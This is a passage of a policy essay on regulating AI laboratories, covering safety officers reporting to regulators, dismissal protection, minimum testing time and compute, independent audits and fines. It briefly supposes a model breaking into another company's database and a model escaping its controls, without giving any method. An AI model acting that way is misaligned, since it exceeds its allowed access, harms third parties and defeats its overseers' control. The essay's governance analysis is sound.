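German data protection officers gained influence by taking reluctant managers to meetings with the regulator. An AI safety officer could do the same, and would often have incidents to tell the regulator about that the law doesn't require the laboratory to report. Under the Illinois Act, most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm, and California State Assembly analysts list a similar narrowing among the changes to SB 53. If a model broke into another company's database but hurt nobody, the safety staff would know, but the incident might never appear in an official report.

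Direct access to the regulator has drawbacks. Colleagues may stop confiding in someone who talks to the government every month. A description of how a model escaped its controls might also help someone repeat it, though a secure channel would reduce that risk. The regulator also needs staff who understand what they are told, and the complaint about the AI Office's small staff suggests it may not have enough of them. Even so, a right to speak to the regulator seems worth having, and it should cover conversations with official auditors and evaluators as well. California and Illinois have already accepted the principle for the gravest dangers.

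The evidence for strong protection from dismissal is weaker. Far more European data protection officers missed discussions than lost their jobs, and protection from dismissal doesn't ensure that they are included. The case against a rule as strict as Germany's is also stronger for a laboratory than for a retailer, because an employee who can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) could do enormous damage, and the company must be able to remove that person the same day.

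A narrower rule could separate access from employment. The company could suspend anyone's access at once, but only the board could dismiss the head of safety. The SEC's rule similarly allows only a fund's board to remove its chief compliance officer. The company and the head of safety would then each give their reasons to the regulator within a few days. This wouldn't have protected the three OpenAI researchers unless it also covered employees below the head of safety. If the reporting requirement, though not the need for board approval, had applied to all covered employees, someone outside the company would have received both accounts while the evidence was fresh.

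### Minimum resources

The evidence supports requiring time and money for safety work more strongly than it supports requiring a titled officer. In the Australian survey, good resources were much more strongly linked to what firms did than having a specialist in charge was. English hospitals had about one full-time clinical safety officer (CSO) each, and they left most of their safety assessments undocumented.

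The best-known proposal for AI is to reserve a fixed share of research spending for safety. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues (2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. Such a target is easy to announce and hard to evade openly, but it is easy to evade quietly because so much work counts as both safety and product development. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it less dangerous and also easier to sell.

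A required spending share might also fail to increase resources for testing the next release. A laboratory could fund excellent research on systems ten years away while giving the team testing next month's model only four days. Legislators could instead require a minimum amount of time and computing power for testing each major model, with the head of safety confirming in writing that the team received it. The regulator would have to revise the minimum regularly, because any fixed number of days would soon look wrong and small updates need less testing than new models. But an auditor can check whether a laboratory met a set minimum, whereas the EU code's term, "appropriate" resources, leaves plenty of room for argument.

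### Outside checks

The evidence is strongest for outside checks. It includes the monitors' effect on violations and the fact that makers of AI devices mostly did only the clinical testing that the FDA required. The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot found that appraising a company couldn't replace reviews of all its moderate-risk products. This is a reason to test an AI laboratory's models as well as interview its staff.

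How effective a check is depends on who does it and what standard they use. The Illinois Act bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and forbids payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who mainly checks whether the developer has followed a framework that the developer wrote. The state receives a redacted report, and DLA Piper finds no explicit right for it to see the full one. The audit would be much more useful if the regulator chose the auditor and could read the full report.

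The Institute for Security and Technology points out that requiring government approval before release works only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. An understaffed office might approve models without adequate review, or delay good ones for months. Ziosi and colleagues likewise think California must strengthen its system for evaluating models. For a few years, then, the people best able to judge a new model may still work for the company that built it, and outside reviewers will depend on what those employees write down and whether they feel free to talk.

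Penalties also need to be large enough to matter. Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation, such as breaking its own framework, and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest developer that counts as large, the first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the EU's maximum for breaking the rules on data protection officers is 2%. A laboratory about to release a valuable model could treat a $1 million fine as a business expense, but not a refusal to let the model go on sale.
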